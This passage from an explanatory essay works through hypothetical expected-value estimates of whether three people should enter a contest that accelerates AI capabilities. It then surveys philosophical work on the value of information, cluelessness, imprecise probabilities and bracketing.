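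Whether entering does more good than harm depends on the risk rate r for all three people. In Gan's model, Nora's and Ravi's entries become harmful once the chance of catastrophe at full speed is above about 1%, and Sofia's once it is above about 11%. Publication could make Ravi's entry harmful even at the lowest risk rate, but only if its net harm were above 850,000 lives, which is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 2,350 of an attack that kills 2 billion people.

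Sofia's result is fragile because her two largest terms nearly cancel, and it depends on how she describes her idea. If the idea gives a fixed cut of 0.02 points, a high risk rate makes the lost day of research outweigh it. If she instead believes the idea is worth one day of the whole field's work, however much that is, the alignment benefit grows with r and exactly offsets the lost day. That leaves the 170,000 people saved by the earlier arrival, so her entry is worth 850 lives in every column. The fixed cut is the more cautious assumption, because an idea she has tested only on puzzles and small games may not become more valuable just because research on the most powerful systems is going quickly.

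What the contest leads Nora to do next could easily matter more than her entry. Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers produce all the reduction in risk. At the middle rate, the average researcher saves about 620,000 lives a year. If entering raised Nora's chance of spending a year as such a researcher by one in a thousand, it would save 620 lives on average, more than three times the harm from her entry. An equal rise in her chance of spending a year on capability work at a frontier company would lead to about 77 deaths on average, based on the earlier estimate for Lena.

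### Comparing the five options

Ravi has the hardest choice, because his entry does the most good at the lowest rate and a great deal of harm at the others. Suppose he gives the lowest rate a 60% chance and the middle rate 40%, and that an entry takes six months. The other options need some assumptions too:

- If he submits only a paper, the method is half as likely to catch on, and its publication harm is the same if it does.
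- If he waits a year, the method is again half as likely to matter, because somebody else may have found it. He has a 20% chance of learning which risk rate is right, and enters only if he learns that it is the lower one.
- If he spends the six months on alignment, he gets a tenth as much done as an average researcher, because he first has to learn the field.

| Ravi's option | Half the break-even | Ten times the break-even | Average on his 60:40 odds |
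|---|---|---|---|
| Enter fully | +15,000 | −308,000 | −114,000 |
| Paper only | +7,500 | −154,000 | −57,000 |
| Wait a year | +1,500 | 0 | +900 |
| Alignment work | +1,550 | +31,000 | +13,300 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these odds he should do the alignment work. Entering is clearly the best option if the lowest rate is right, but the possible harm is about twenty times the possible good. He would have to be more than 95% sure that the lowest rate is right for entering to beat staying out, and more than 96% sure for it to beat alignment work.

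Waiting is worth little because he doesn't expect to learn much. Waiting would look better if he spent the year on alignment, but that is a sixth option.

Nora should prefer alignment work at every rate, even if she too is only a tenth as productive as an average researcher. Six months of it would save 1,550 lives at the lowest rate, compared with 11 for her contest entry. If she wouldn't do alignment work, she is choosing between the contest and a hobby, and the small numbers in her row apply.

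Sofia already does alignment research, so every hour she spends on the contest takes time from valuable work. Her entry is worth about three months of her ordinary work at the lowest rate, but less than two hours at the middle rate. She might do better with the paper track, where she would write about her idea without building a competitive solver. Suppose this reduces the speed-up to a tenth of a day and halves her chance of being noticed. At the middle rate, the paper is then worth 3,700 lives, or about eleven hours of her research. If she would have run the experiments anyway, only the extra time spent writing them up for the contest counts, and the paper could be worthwhile.

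### When to find out more first

Someone deciding whether to enter may be able to learn something first. The value of that information is the expected value of deciding after she learns it, minus the expected value of deciding now. It is never negative if she gives up nothing to get the information and uses it well. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler call the resulting advice Good's Principle: anyone who can see the result of a relevant experiment without giving anything up should wait for it.

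Ravi's best choice now is alignment work, worth 13,300 lives on average. If he could first learn the risk rate, he would enter at the lower rate and do alignment work at the higher one:

0.6 × 15,000 + 0.4 × 31,000 = 21,400

Knowing the answer is therefore worth about 8,100 lives. A week of his alignment work is worth about 500 lives, so spending a week on the question is worthwhile if that week has more than about a 6% chance of settling it.

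Ravi is unlikely to settle the rate by reading for a week, since people who have studied the risk for years still disagree about it by a factor of a hundred or more. He would do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether his method also makes large models easier to check. Based on the sensitivity table, the method would need to remove about 0.19 points of hazard to reverse the sign at the middle rate. A week of experiments could show him whether there is any such benefit worth pursuing.

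Sofia can learn something useful more easily. Suppose that, at the middle rate, her idea has an even chance of cutting the hazard by 0.04 points and an even chance of doing nothing. The average is still 0.02 points. Entering is worth +8,750 lives if the idea works and −7,650 if it doesn't. If she first consults a specialist who can tell whether it works 80% of the time, and enters only after a favourable answer, the expected value rises from 550 lives to about 2,700.

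The advice is worth about 2,200 lives, before counting the time an entry takes. A week of Sofia's own research is worth about 12,000 lives, and an hour is worth about 350. So she should email the specialist but not spend a week investigating.

Nora has nothing to look up if she is willing to do alignment work, because it beats her entry at all three risk rates.

### When even the sign is unknown

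Ravi's choice depends on whether he is 94% or 97% sure of the lowest risk rate, and he has no evidence that can distinguish the two. He may reasonably feel he has no idea whether entering would help or harm.

Philosophers call this cluelessness. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* separates a simple kind from a complex one. In her example of the simple kind, she stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children's lives will affect the world far more than the help did. These effects don't shrink with time and are very unlikely to cancel out. But she has no more reason to expect a dictator among the descendants if she helps than if she doesn't. The unknown effects therefore contribute nothing to the expected value, and she should help.

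In complex cases, people have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad. She can't assume that these arguments balance, because they don't mirror each other. Ravi is in the same position. Earlier cures and less time for alignment research are different kinds of consequence, and he can't infer the strength of the case for one from the case for the other.

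A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Her treatment of the simple cases does rely on giving possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them, and that rule can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is 50% if the options are "red" and "not red", but 10% if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that the rule needs limits, but that doctors and scientists couldn't learn from trials without some version of it.

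Ravi could **use a best guess**, picking the probability that seems most reasonable to him and choosing the option with the highest expected value. If he settles on 90%, entering is worth −17,300 lives, so he stays out. This method always gives an answer, and it is what most people do when they take a job or buy a house. The main objection is that the number is arbitrary. A friend with the same evidence might settle on 99%, which makes entering worth +11,800 lives, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

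Ravi could instead say that the probability lies between 90% and 99%. Formally, he then has a set of probability functions instead of one. The standard rule for learning, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update each function in the set separately on the new evidence.

He still needs a rule for choosing. Greaves considers three, and if Ravi compares only entering with staying out, they give him different answers:

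- A liberal rule permits an option unless some other option is better on every function in the set. Ravi may enter or stay out.
- A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other option is better on any function. Ravi may do neither, although he has to do one of them.
- On a third rule, an option is definitely permissible only if all the functions agree that nothing beats it. Since they disagree, it is indeterminate whether Ravi may enter.

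Elga (2010) makes the main objection to ranges in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, and a friend offers her two bets in succession. On the first, she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. On the second, she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. But the first is a good bet only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Her range extends past both limits, so a liberal rule lets her refuse each bet. The rule therefore lets her turn down a certain $5, which Elga considers irrational.

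She could avoid this by always using the middle of her range, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to her, and the range would no longer affect what she does. Chandler answers that Elga hasn't justified a requirement this strong, and that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version.

Ranges also cause trouble for the value of information, because learning something can make a range wider, an effect called dilation. Suppose Ravi tosses a fair coin without looking, and a reliable friend tells him that it landed heads if and only if the lowest risk rate is right. He gave heads a probability of exactly 50% before, but now he has to give it the same range as the risk rate, 90% to 99%. With a vaguer starting range, he could end up knowing almost nothing about the coin. Pedersen and Wheeler discuss the objection that dilation conflicts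 with Good's Principle, since a person might prefer not to hear free evidence that would widen her range.

The third rule is to accept that there may be no answer. Greaves finds it the most promising because it explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Ravi has to choose, but it is indeterminate which option he is permitted to choose. Greaves also raises the main objection to this account. Choosing a degree, having children and even giving up caffeine involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet few people are paralysed by these choices, so either Ravi should worry less or something else explains his discomfort.

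Recent work has tried to find advice that holds up even when the sign is unknown. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe an essay competition on cluelessness that drew 76 entries. In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley proposes ruling out any option that isn't best under at least one probability in the range. This removes three of Ravi's five options, leaving entering and alignment work. The paper-only option is always worth half as much as entering, so tossing a coin between entering and alignment work beats it whatever the risk rate. Alignment work also beats waiting and staying out at both rates.

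Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but wasn't persuaded that the surviving options deserve much weight. Continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company, for example, might be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another, and so might Ravi's entry.

Magnus Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the ranges favour one option. One of his formulas divides the gap between the midpoints of the two options' expected-value ranges by half their combined width. For Ravi, entering runs from −17,300 to +11,800 and alignment work from +1,800 to +4,500, so alignment work comes out ahead by 0.37, where 1 would mean that the ranges just touch. Clifton objects that the ends of such ranges are vague. If Ravi's percentage range began at 95% instead of 90%, entering would come out ahead by 0.41.

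The competition had set aside up to $50,000 for an essay that significantly changed the judges' minds, and they didn't award it.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, instead propose setting aside the effects a person is clueless about and deciding on the rest. They argue that this generally favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Ravi might then ignore his effect on AI altogether and compare the prize money and what he would learn with what he could get from spending the six months on something else. The main objection is that the rule can rank options in a circle, with entering better than waiting, waiting better than alignment work, and alignment work better than entering. Kollin and colleagues reply that a version of their rule for a series of choices prevents anyone from exploiting the circle to leave him worse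 off.
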